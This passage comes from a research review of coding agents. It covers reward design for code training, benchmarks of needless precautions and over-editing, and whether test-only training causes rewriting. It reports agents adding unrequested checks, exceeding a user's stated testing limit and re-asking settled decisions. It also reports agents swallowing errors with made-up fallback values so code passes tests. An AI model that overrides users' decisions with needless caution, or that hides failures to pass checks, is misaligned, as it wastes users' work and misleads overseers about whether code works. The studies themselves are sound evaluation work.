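The disadvantage of all-or-nothing rewards may be small by the end of training. Li and colleagues compared them with pass-rate rewards on three models. In their main experiment, pass-rate rewards sped up early learning, but the final success rates were 40.9% with pass-rate rewards and 40.6% with all-or-nothing rewards. On another model, all-or-nothing rewards reached 46.4% and pass-rate rewards 44.2%. They suspect that GRPO's normalization produced some of the early gain by amplifying partial passes when full passes were scarce. Starting with pass-rate rewards and switching to all-or-nothing rewards after a third of the run didn't help either.

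Jing and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their full reward led to correct programs on 54.6% of test tasks, and removing the credit for failed programs cut this to 39.5%. But a plain all-or-nothing reward, which also gives failed programs no credit, reached 50.0%. They ran each version with a single random seed and warn that the comparison can't show which parts of the reward are necessary.

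Scoring a crash above a wrong answer would overcorrect. In a group with seven wrong answers and one crash, the crash would get an advantage of 2.65, and the easiest way for a model to produce a crash is to write a program that raises an error on its first line.

### Tests that require an error

A test can also check that a program reports its failures. For the shop's price function, a test could supply a database whose connection always drops and pass only if the function raises an error.

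```python
def test_lost_connection_is_reported():
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        get_price(BrokenDatabase(), 7)
```

This test passes only if the function raises a `ConnectionError`. The version with the silent fallback returns 0 instead, so it fails. Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding this test lowers that version's reward from 1 to 0.

Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, included such requirements in a training reward. One task was to write a C++ program that cleans up North American phone numbers and raises an error for invalid ones, such as a number whose exchange code begins with 1. The reward was the average of twelve checks, each worth 1 if it passed and −1 if it failed, so every failed check lowered the reward by a sixth. After training, the model solved this task on the first try in all four trials, up from one of four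 at an earlier stage. It did worse on two other tasks, falling from three successes to none on one. The model had been through other training between the two measurements, and nobody counted swallowed errors, so the result shows little about the remedy.

Averaging the check results also lets a program earn a positive reward while hiding some errors. A program that passed ten checks and swallowed the errors in the other two would still earn two thirds of a point. If the reward required all twelve checks to pass, a program that swallowed a single required error would earn the same as one that failed every check.

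The tests have to be precise, too. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes models writing code to pass tests that expect an error. The most common kind of wrong solution was too lenient. In one case, a video post could hold either an embed code or a file, and the program had to raise an error if it received both. The test used the embed code "something". The model's code passed, but it would have accepted a file with an empty embed code, which the original code rejected.

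A test can also be too narrow. An agent's code might reasonably raise its own error, `PriceUnavailable`, when the connection is lost, but the test above would fail it. Unless the task names the error type, a fairer test would accept any error and reject any returned price.

### Injecting faults

Giving `get_price` a broken database is fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose to see how a program responds. It suits this problem better than tests of invalid input, because rejecting a bad phone number takes extra code, and rewarding that code might encourage more checks elsewhere. `get_price` passes the broken-database test if it has no `try` block, so the shortest code earns the reward.

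Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, used injected faults to evaluate agents, though not to train them. They had agents build 200 systems made of small cooperating services, then injected 13 kinds of fault, which caused 1,615 failures. The systems wrote plenty of log entries, but the logs contained explicit evidence of the fault in only 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the model. These figures don't measure how often the code swallowed exceptions, since a program can fail openly and still leave a useless log.

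Written guidance on logging raised the rate by 8.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but by only 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents failed to follow constructive requests about logging 67% of the time. Telling agents to report failures properly is therefore a weak substitute for testing whether they do.

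The tests that produce the reward can also hide errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system in which 67 automatic checks passed for months while running empty code, because the program looked for their code under the wrong name. The fault was discovered only when someone deliberately broke the system to validate a new check and the check didn't fail. A training reward with the same bug would give every attempt full marks. Mishra and colleagues guard against this by treating a pass without a complete record of the twelve checks as a fault in the test equipment. They give that attempt the average score of the valid ones so that it doesn't push the model either way.

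### Graders that look for swallowed errors

A grader could instead read the code and deduct points for swallowed errors. The deduction would have to exceed 0.3 to cancel the incentive in the 2022 ladder. No published training experiment seems to have used such a grader, so the evidence comes from graders used for other purposes.

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) gives an example from an agent that writes small programs to play Minecraft. A program for collecting flint fell back on a cruder way of digging when the proper command was unavailable, which hid the real failure. The agent received automatic feedback to "fail loudly rather than naive fallback", and the revised program dropped the workaround and let the error through. A single case can't show how often such feedback works.

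Language models may be unreliable judges of this fault. Parris gave one, MiniMax M2, three files in which the scanner had marked 22 checks as failed, and the model marked 17 of them as passed. Parris concludes that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. The disagreement could also arise because the scanner flagged harmless code, which Parris accepts can happen, and the comparison doesn't include a human verdict on the disputed checks.

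A simple rule against catching an error and returning a value would flag harmless code. Hora and Fraser describe a function in Flask, a popular web framework, that checks whether one file path lies inside another. If the check raises an error, the function catches it and returns `False`. This happens in 98% of calls during Flask's tests, and `False` is the right answer each time. The price function has the same structure, but the 0 it returns is made up. A grader has to know what the returned value means to tell the two functions apart.

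A rule about `try` blocks would also miss other ways of hiding an error. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* reports that current models habitually supply default values for dictionary keys that should always exist. In Python, `prices.get(item_id, 0)` returns 0 for a missing item without any `try` block, and a model that lost points for catching exceptions could learn to write that instead.

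## How overcautious are current agents, and what does it cost?

Luo and colleagues built the paired tasks of *ParanoiaEval* from 18,922 sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. Screening software picked out candidate stretches of work, and two experts reviewed them. They agreed that in 5,574 stretches the agent took a precaution that the available evidence made unnecessary. One session can contain several such stretches, so 5,574 out of 18,922 is not the share of sessions with an unnecessary precaution. The experts sorted the stretches into 44 recurring situations, which became the basis for 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects.

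In each pair of tasks, one fact decides whether a precaution is needed, and one of the tasks removes or reverses it. That fact is always a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", rather than an instruction such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out for itself whether the precaution is needed. If it takes the same precaution in both tasks, it isn't responding to the risk.

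### Four ways to deal with a risk

The pairs follow a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which someone facing a risk can avoid, transfer, mitigate or accept it.

In one task, the agent has to replace an old way of counting bits with a newer Python method. The project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so a fallback for older versions could never run. The paired version includes a note that another tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of the file, which makes the fallback reasonable.

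Transferring a risk means leaving it to someone or something else. The agent fixes one line in a program that loads settings, in a project with continuous integration, a service that tests every proposed change automatically. Here it covers three operating systems and six versions of Python. An agent that runs the whole test suite itself, or adds its own checking script, duplicates that work. The paired version has no automatic tests. (The bug happens to be a swallowed error: the loader treats any failed import as a missing file.)

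Mitigation reduces a risk to an acceptable level and no further. In one version of the task, the user asks whether the tests pass and says that running one named test file "is all that is needed", so an agent that runs other files has exceeded the user's limit. The paired version doesn't state a limit.

Finally, a user can accept a risk. One user asks the agent to change a version number from 0.16.1.pre1 to 0.16.1 and states that this is the final release. Asking for confirmation would be reasonable without that statement, but here the user has already decided.

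The transfer tasks are the most debatable. Continuous integration runs the tests automatically, so a full test run on the agent's own machine is redundant. But it can find a fault sooner, and that may be worth more than the computing time.

### How often agents take needless precautions

Luo and colleagues ran four Claude models in Claude Code and four GPT models in Codex, three times on each version of each task, for 9,600 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the runs and matched human experts' verdicts in 96.5% of 200 test cases. When a Claude model rejudged 3,200 runs, no agent's rate changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

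When the fact made a precaution unnecessary, the agents still took it in 24.2% of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 11.2%, and Claude Opus 5 the highest, at 58.7%. The other six were between 17.7% and 25.5%, so Opus 5 is an outlier.

Without the fact, the average was 48.4%, so the agents respond to evidence, but only about half as much as they should. An agent can have a low rate because it responds to the fact or because it seldom takes these precautions at all. Sonnet 4.6 took them in only 30.0% of runs even when they were reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 took them in 51.3% of runs without the fact and 17.7% with it, so it was better at telling the two situations apart.

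| Treatment of the risk | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Transfer | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Mitigation | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| Acceptance | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Stating a limit on checking had by far the largest effect. GPT-5.6 Luna exceeded the limit in 25.3% of mitigation runs when the user stated it, and did enough checking to have exceeded it in 94% of runs when the user didn't. The agents without a limit broke no rule, but their extra work wasn't always useful. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to run every test in the project, hit components that needed a missing package, and reported 86 errors after 44.6 seconds. With the limit, it ran only one test file and reported 69 passing tests in 10.3 seconds.

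Luo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that risk reduction has no natural stopping point, but their design can't exclude the simpler explanation that the result depends on where each fact appears. The mitigation and acceptance facts are in the user's instructions, while the avoidance and transfer facts are mostly in the project's files. An agent is unlikely to miss a sentence in its instructions, but it can overlook a file, or read it and not see its relevance. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest putting the same fact in both places.

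A user who wants less checking can write the limit into the request, which works whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more for the theory, because if agents often overlook the files that make a guard pointless, part of their overcaution comes from poor information rather than indifference to needless work, and penalizing that work would be an indirect fix.

All eight agents also ran at high reasoning effort. Anthropic's advice against unrequested tidying is meant for higher effort settings, so the rates might be lower at ordinary settings.

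### Passing the tests hides the problem

The eight agents completed between 88.3% and 97.6% of the tasks. The more successful agents tended to take more needless precautions (rank correlation 0.55), but with only eight agents, this could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Runs with a needless precaution passed 92.7% of the time, and the averages that Luo and colleagues report imply a pass rate of about 94.5% for the other runs. A reward for passing would be nearly the same on average for both groups, as one would expect if such rewards fail to discourage needless work. The small gap isn't good evidence that precautions cause failures, because harder tasks could easily lead to more precautions and more failures.

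The benchmark can't test the stronger claim that rewards push agents towards caution. By design, it covers only situations where the precaution has nothing left to prevent or someone has already decided how much prevention is enough. A habit that helps on one training task in a hundred would look as useless here as one that never helps.

### What developers will accept

Luo and colleagues also asked 20 developers, each with at least five years' professional experience, to rate 800 runs that had completed their tasks. Half of the runs contained a needless precaution. Two developers rated each run without knowing which model had produced it or what the judge had decided.

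They would accept the output as it was in 38% of cases with a needless precaution and 78% of cases without one. Their average satisfaction was 2.58 and 3.85, respectively, on a five-point scale. They would accept 52% of outputs with a minor excess, such as one or two extra lines or one quick extra test run, and 27% of those with a clear excess.

The gap was widest in the mitigation tasks, at 28% against 80%. Over half of those tasks changed no files, so reading time seems unlikely to have been the developers' main concern. They may have objected to the agent ignoring a limit the user had stated.

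If needless precautions caused the whole gap, the average agent would lose about 10 acceptable outputs in every 100 (24.2% of runs times 40 points), and Opus 5 about 23. These estimates are probably too high for everyday work, because the developers saw a list of the agent's actions along with the fact that made each precaution needless, and were asked to mark unnecessary steps. A reviewer who sees only the finished patch may never learn that the agent ran the test suite twice. The developers also all came from one region.

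### Undoing a patch block by block

The evidence from finished patches is more favourable. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models produced in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 tasks from Python projects, and 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

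The three Microsoft researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If all the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

Suppose `parse_date("")` should return nothing, but it raises an error. An agent fixes that and, in other parts of the file, adds a type check, renames a variable and leaves a debugging message behind. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four changed blocks is needed.

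Goel and colleagues did the same to the patches human developers had written for those tasks. Without that comparison the results would mean little, because tests never cover everything a patch is meant to do.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Most of the difference was in test files. Without them the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Of the edits that the tasks' own tests didn't require, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, code made up 58% of these edits.

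On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in the average agent patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the average developer patch. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about the same, at 20% and 22%.

The 11% understates how much unneeded code there is. Many patches have only one block of code, and undoing it brings the bug back, so these patches automatically count as having no unneeded code. Across all patches combined, 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' blocks are unneeded.

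The method can also overcount or undercount unneeded guards. If two guards protect against the same fault, undoing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as unneeded even if the program needs one of them. A needless guard in the same block as the fix counts as needed, because undoing the block removes the fix too. If an agent wrote the shop's price function from scratch, the whole function, including its `try` block, would count as a single needed block. This undercounting matters a lot for measuring overcaution, since wrapping the fix in a guard is the habit that people complain about.

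### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

A patch may pass the tests without a block only because the tests are weak. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write short scripts that call the code around each apparently unneeded block. They ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. Under this stricter check, a block counted as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour and the developer's patch behaved like the full patch.

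This reclassified 35% of the agents' apparently unneeded blocks and 84% of the developers'. In the average patch, the unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers. Twelve models now did significantly worse than developers, and none did better.

But the stricter check favours the developers, because it uses their own patches as the standard. It counts a developer's untested block as needed if the block changes behaviour at all, but an agent's only if it changes behaviour in the way the developer chose. When Goel and colleagues counted any block that changed behaviour as needed, for both groups, the unneeded share was 2.2% for agents and 3.0% for developers, so the agents again did slightly better.

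How overcautious the agents are depends on how one regards behaviour that nobody asked for. About 45% of their apparently unneeded blocks made the program do something that the developer's version doesn't, such as raising or swallowing an error on an unusual input. Some of these blocks may handle a case the developer overlooked, and others may mask a bug. The study has no human judgments of which blocks a reviewer would want to remove.

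Only 11% of the apparently unneeded blocks had no effect on any script. These are inert guards and duplicate checks, such as validating a date twice, and they make up under 3% of all the agents' code blocks. By this measure, purely redundant code is rare in successful patches, at least when it is separate from the fix.

### Are the extra tests worth having?

If most of the extra lines are tests, the downside of the larger patches depends on how good those tests are. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' patched code. The tests the agents added caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total.

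These tests clearly serve a purpose, but the study doesn't show whether they justify the time needed to read and maintain them. It used planted bugs, which harmed no one, and it didn't measure reviewing time. A small fix that will never change again may not need a permanent test, even a good one.

### Removing the excess afterwards

Agents wrote most of their unneeded code as part of the solution. Goel and colleagues traced each of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step in which the agent wrote it, and 83% came from the steps in which the agent wrote its fix. Only 154 (about 4%) came from exploring or debugging, though the researchers had predicted that much of the code would be left over from debugging.

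Stopping earlier doesn't help much. In patches that agents kept editing after their own tests first passed, the unneeded share was 29% at that point and 30% at the end.

The researchers also asked each model (or a close relative) to justify every block of the finished patch and drop any it couldn't justify. By the stricter check, 66% of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but they dropped only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. Of the patches regraded afterwards, 98% still passed. This method is close to the remedy for silent fallbacks in which a model reviews its own changes. The results suggest that such a review does little harm but misses most of the unneeded blocks.

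The other approach was automatic pruning, which undoes a block whenever the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. It found 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their tasks. It also ran on only 2,495 patches, because the rest had no test command that could be reused reliably. Removing only the blocks that both methods flagged kept 98% of patches working but eliminated just 27% of the unneeded code.

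Pruning fails for the same reason that an outcome reward can fail to teach useful guards: no test triggers the faults that they prevent.

### Long patches and rejected ones

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found more bloat than Goel and colleagues did, also on SWE-bench Verified. They excluded tests, new files and everything not written in Python, then compared the length of each successful patch, in characters, with that of the human fix. For every model, more than 15% of these patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human fix, and newer models tended to write longer patches.

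Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Wang and colleagues averaged the ratio over patches, so a few enormous patches raise the average, and they counted comments inside Python files. They also used a different agent program and earlier models.

Two language models then labelled the reasons why patches were longer than the human fix. A patch could have several labels, and the models chose wordy code for around 60% of these longer patches, changes beyond the task for 50–65%, and overly defensive code for 20–30%. The share of all successful patches labelled overly defensive is smaller than 20–30%, because that figure covers only the longer ones.

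Even that figure probably overstates the problem of defensive code. The labelling instructions required the models to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, and to count any error handling it lacked as defensive. A useful guard that the developer forgot would therefore count against the agent. Defensive code contributes to the bloat, but wordiness and unrequested changes are more common.

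Passing patches can have worse problems than length. The same two models each found at least one difference in behaviour from the human fix in 57% of the successful patches that Wang and colleagues examined. According to Goel and colleagues' summary of a research note for the evaluation group METR (Whitfill and colleagues, 2026), project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. The share lost to overcaution can be no higher than that and is probably far lower, since maintainers can also reject a patch because it is wrong, breaks something else or ignores the project's style.

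### Code that an agent keeps extending

A single patch may have costs that appear only when someone has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, and it never sees the tests.

They measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. Each function $f$ gets a weight

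$$\operatorname{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)},$$

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. A program with one 100-line function of 20 paths (weight 200) and five 25-line functions of 4 paths (weight 20 each) has an erosion of 67%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent wrote two nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the shared code into its own function.

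The agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 human-written Python projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that the agents' code decays several times faster per step than the human code does. It's hard to put much weight on this comparison, because each benchmark stage adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project's history may be a one-line fix.

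Little of this decay looks like caution. Needless guards can raise erosion because each extra `if` adds a path, but so can any new feature. The density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3% over the attempts, while duplication rose by 96%. The agents were mostly copying code, which isn't a precaution, though it does harm that a reward for passing tests doesn't measure.

Orlanski and colleagues then tested three GPT models with a prompt that lists wordy and over-engineered habits to avoid. The prompt cut verbosity by about 30% and erosion by between a third and more than a half. The code started out cleaner but still decayed from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4. The prompt also raised the cost per stage by 11% to 25%.

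The prompt may also have lowered success. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages without the prompt and at 18 with it. GPT-5.4 fell from 21 to 18, and GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 22. Anthropic saw no measurable loss when users told Fable 5.1 to keep its additions in proportion. Part of the benchmark's drop could be an artefact, because Orlanski and colleagues compared against each model's best run without the prompt.

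*FixedBench* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) covers the extreme case, in which the code is already correct and the agent should change nothing. Luo and colleagues describe its finding as an "action bias", a tendency to modify such code anyway. Training could plausibly encourage this bias. For example, the Qwen Team accepts a bug-fixing task for training only if the unrepaired code fails the tests, so an agent never earns a reward on these tasks by leaving the code alone.

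### Why one model can look both restrained and overcautious

Six models appear in both of the largest studies, and the two rankings have almost nothing in common.

| Model | Runs with a needless precaution (Luo and colleagues) | Unneeded code blocks in the average patch (Goel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 7.6% |
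| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 12.7% |

Opus 5 was by far the most overcautious agent in *ParanoiaEval*, but it left significantly less unneeded code than human developers when Goel and colleagues checked it against the tests. Haiku 4.5 took the fewest needless precautions of the six and left the most unneeded code.

Different agent programs are unlikely to explain this. Luo and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, while Goel and colleagues ran it mainly in Copilot. But when Goel and colleagues compared Opus 5's patches from both programs on the same tasks, the share of code that was needed differed by less than half a percentage point.

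A more likely reason is that much overcaution doesn't change the patch. If an agent reruns a test suite, makes a backup and deletes it, or asks for permission it already has, the finished code is the same. Luo and colleagues count all of these actions, none of which can be detected from patches alone. Opus 5 did worst on the acceptance tasks, where it took a needless precaution in 70.7% of runs. A typical fault in these tasks is asking the user to reconfirm a decision.

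The studies also judge agents by different standards. Goel and colleagues compare agents with developers, who also leave unneeded code, so an agent can match them and still be overcautious. Luo and colleagues compare agents with what the evidence in the task calls for, which is closer to the definition of overcaution. But they built every task around a precaution that agents are known to take without need. Their 24.2% is the rate at which agents took the unneeded precaution in these tasks, and such situations may come up less often in ordinary work.

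## Does training on test results make models rewrite more than they need to?

A study of a finished agent can show that it does too much, but it can't show which stage of training is responsible. Two groups of researchers have come closer to identifying the stage by training models on test results alone and measuring how their edits changed.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for designing chips. To get enough buggy programs, they first had the models introduce bugs into correct ones. The reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. As training went on, accuracy rose, but so did the ratio of changed lines to total lines. It eventually passed 0.6, which is equivalent to changing more than 12 lines in a 20-line function.

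On separate test sets, they also counted repairs that were both correct and minimal, meaning no larger than the reference fix.

| Model and language | Correct repairs, before and after training | Correct and minimal repairs | Share of correct repairs that were minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |
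| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |

In three of the four rows, minimal repairs became rarer, so the trained models must have rewritten code on some tasks where they used to make a small fix. The exception is the 3B model on Python, which repaired far more programs after training but made barely more minimal repairs. Training on Python alone also cut minimal repairs in Verilog from 36.4% to 10.9%, although correct repairs fell too, from 57.1% to 48.8%.

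Ke and colleagues think the models learned to make large changes until they reached a correct solution, instead of finding the bug. This is plausible for short exercises, which may be easier for a model to solve from scratch than to debug. If so, the reward encouraged rewriting rather than just failing to discourage it.

Over-editing isn't always cautious, though, because it can remove safeguards. One test program rounds a number supplied as text, but a bug made it round halves the wrong way. Changing two lines fixes it. The model trained only on correctness instead replaced the whole function with one about half as long, which still rounded negative halves the wrong way and no longer had the guard for empty text.

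More often, over-editing adds guards. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) sorts 530 heavily over-edited but passing repairs by five frontier models into overlapping categories. The models had added broad validation, checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of the repairs, and had solved the task again instead of patching the existing code in 63.2%. Growth in edit size is therefore a reasonable warning sign of overcaution, but a poor measure of it, because edits also grow when a model solves the task again.

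### A weaker result with newer models

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing. They used GRPO with a pass/fail reward to train Qwen3.5-4B on programs with single-line bugs. The average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. They report that this growth came after the pass rate began to level off, so 3.94 may not be the average at the start of training.

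During the same run, they regularly asked the model to fix 200 programs that had no bugs. It left 30.8% of them untouched at the start and 20.5% by the end.

They then compared models of three sizes before and after test-only training, using 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 correct ones. Edit precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed.

| Model | Lines edited per buggy program | Edit precision | Correct programs left untouched | Correct programs broken |
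|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| 9B | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27B | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

The two smaller models edited fewer lines after training, which is hard to reconcile with the training curve. But average precision fell at all three sizes, and these figures understate the fall. An attempt that repairs nothing has a precision of zero, so fixing more bugs should have raised the average. Dividing precision by the share of faults repaired roughly estimates the precision of successful repairs. This estimate fell from 74% to 50% for the 4B model, from 83% to 61% for the 9B model and from 67% to 61% for the 27B model.

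A few very large rewrites can greatly raise the average line count but barely change average precision. Training may have made such rewrites rarer while adding unnecessary lines to ordinary fixes.

Training on test results also had mixed effects on correct programs, which the models edited more often but broke less often. Before this training, the models already edited between 63% and 69% of the correct programs they were given. Training added 11 percentage points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest, so most of the tendency was present beforehand. Among the correct programs that the 9B model edited, the share it broke fell from 29% to 16%.

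There are two reasons to be cautious about results from the 4B model, which was used for the training curves. In a separate comparison of reward settings, the same model trained on tests alone had a precision of 33.4%, which would shrink the fall in precision from 5.8 points to 2.4. Its score on CruxEval, a benchmark that measures how well models understand what code does, also dropped by 21.3 points after test-only training, while the 9B model's score rose by 2.4. Some of the 4B model's over-editing may therefore result from a training run that damaged it more generally.

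On larger tasks the effect is inconsistent. In a set of multi-line and repository-level bugs, test-only training lowered precision by 2.7 points at 4B and 9.0 points at 27B, but raised it by 0.1 points at 9B. On SWE-bench Verified, the 27B model's successful patches changed 62% more lines than the human fixes before test-only training and 47% more afterward. But when Zhan and colleagues applied the human fix before the agent started, the trained model broke 13.1% of the projects, compared with 11.0% for the starting model.

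### Did the reward push, or did the edits drift?

Zhan and colleagues also sampled 16 repairs per training task from the starting 4B and 9B models and found that smaller edits passed slightly more often, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Since GRPO reinforces whatever correlates with passing, it should at first have pushed these models towards smaller edits.

That fits the fall in edited lines on new tasks, but not the growth on the training tasks. The correlation may have changed sign during training. Perhaps the models got better at rewriting whole functions, so rewriting became the safer choice.

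Edit size may also have drifted because the reward did little to constrain it. Training changes some of a model's habits as a side effect of changing others. Zhan and colleagues calculated how a test-only reward would have scored the attempts from one of their training runs. In 65% of the groups, every attempt would have received the same reward, so nothing in those groups would have corrected an increase in edit size. Drift should vary between repeated runs and sometimes make edits smaller, whereas a reward that favored larger edits should increase edit size in nearly all of them.

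The results for Qwen2.5-Coder suggest that training pushed it to rewrite more than it needed to, since the share of correct repairs that were minimal fell by at least 17 points in every row. The results for the newer models could be explained with or without such an effect.

### The starting models weren't blank slates

The starting models in Zhan and colleagues' study had already been through a good deal of training, although the paper calls them "base" models. The 4B and 9B versions wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per task on average and hit the length limit half the time, behaviour that usually comes from reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team, which made them, has described training Qwen models on repository tasks with all-or-nothing test rewards. The "before" figures may therefore already include much of the effect of training on tests. If so, the small changes show only the effect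 of further training.

Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, before training on automatically checked answers became a major stage, so it was probably less affected by such training at the start of the study. It also shows a larger effect. This is consistent with models learning to over-edit early in test-based training and changing less after that, though the two studies also differ in their tasks and measures.

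GPT-4 also rewrote more than it needed to, and it is probably too old for heavy training on test results to be the cause. Ke and colleagues found that the model, which OpenAI first released in 2023, repaired 69.5% of the Verilog programs, but only 2.3% of its attempts were both correct and minimal. In Python, the figures were 84.5% and 52.2%. Asking GPT-4 to make minimal changes raised correct, minimal repairs in Verilog to 22.1%, but lowered correct repairs overall to 56.0%.

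Test-only training probably increases over-editing in some models, but "root cause" is too strong. Models over-edited before this kind of training became common, and the newer models already showed most of their over-editing before Zhan and colleagues trained them.

### Raters who like thorough-looking code

Many models also learn from ratings by people or other models. Parris suspects that human raters prefer code that looks careful, and some over-editing looks designed to impress. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, 23.6% of the excessive repairs added features such as plots or more polished reports. Adding a plot that nobody requested shouldn't help a model pass a test for a bug fix, but it might earn a higher rating.

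Developers' ratings in *ParanoiaEval* showed that they dislike precautions they know are needless. Luo and colleagues also cite research that found over-engineering was a leading reason developers reverted agents' code. But someone who compares two answers for a minute may not know which checks are needless, and may count the needless ones in the longer answer's favor.

If raters taught models to add guards, the habit should have been strong in the older models that learned mainly from ratings. But *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes older models as writing readable code that often broke. That is one programmer's impression, however, and GPT-4's edits in Verilog show that a model of that era could edit heavily.

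Researchers could easily test whether raters and reward models score code higher when it includes unnecessary guards. They could take working functions, add a guard that can never trigger, and compare the scores of the two versions.

### Imitation of tutorials and earlier AI output

Tutorials often include validation and error handling to teach these practices, and a growing share of public code is written by AI. A model could learn to add too many guards from either.

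Ordinary human code also contains many suppressed exceptions that models could copy. In Parris's scan, the human files had 70% as many as the agents' files. Simple imitation doesn't explain the remaining 30%, unless the models gave extra weight to tutorials or AI-written code.

Agents may also add needless checks because they copy the code around them or follow a project's written instructions for coding assistants. Luo and colleagues guarded against both when they built *ParanoiaEval* by leaving out projects dominated by AI-written code and deleting files of instructions for particular assistants. The agents still took needless precautions, so the habit doesn't depend on a bad example in the project.

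Bigger models generally imitate their training text better. Bigger Qwen2.5-Coder models pass more tests, but according to *When Models Edit Too Much*, their edits don't become steadily more faithful to the original code. This is weak evidence either way, because a model that imitates careful programmers better should edit less, while one that imitates tutorials better might edit more.

### Not knowing what can go wrong

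A programmer who has worked on a project for years knows which values can be missing, while a model new to the project may add checks for missing values because it lacks that information.

The avoidance tasks in *ParanoiaEval* test this explanation because the project contains proof that the failure can't happen. Adding that proof removed less than a quarter of the precautions overall. The reduction ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two experts had checked that an agent would come across the proof while doing the task, which makes it less likely that the agents never saw it, but they may not have understood what it implied.

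Missing knowledge could matter more during training. Many training tasks ask for a single function and hide the tests, so the model can't see what code will call the function or what inputs it will pass. Guarding against every possible input makes sense in that case. A model that learns this habit might keep it in a real project, where it could check how the function is called.

Zhan and colleagues' analysis of the models' reasoning gives some evidence that over-editing isn't caused by failure to find the bug. Before test-only training, the 9B model quoted every buggy line in its reasoning on 43% of tasks. Afterwards it did so on 78%, yet its edit precision fell slightly. It apparently found the right line more often but still changed about 11 others. The trained model also quoted more code in general, so it may have quoted some buggy lines without recognizing the bug.

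### Hidden tests that reward edge cases

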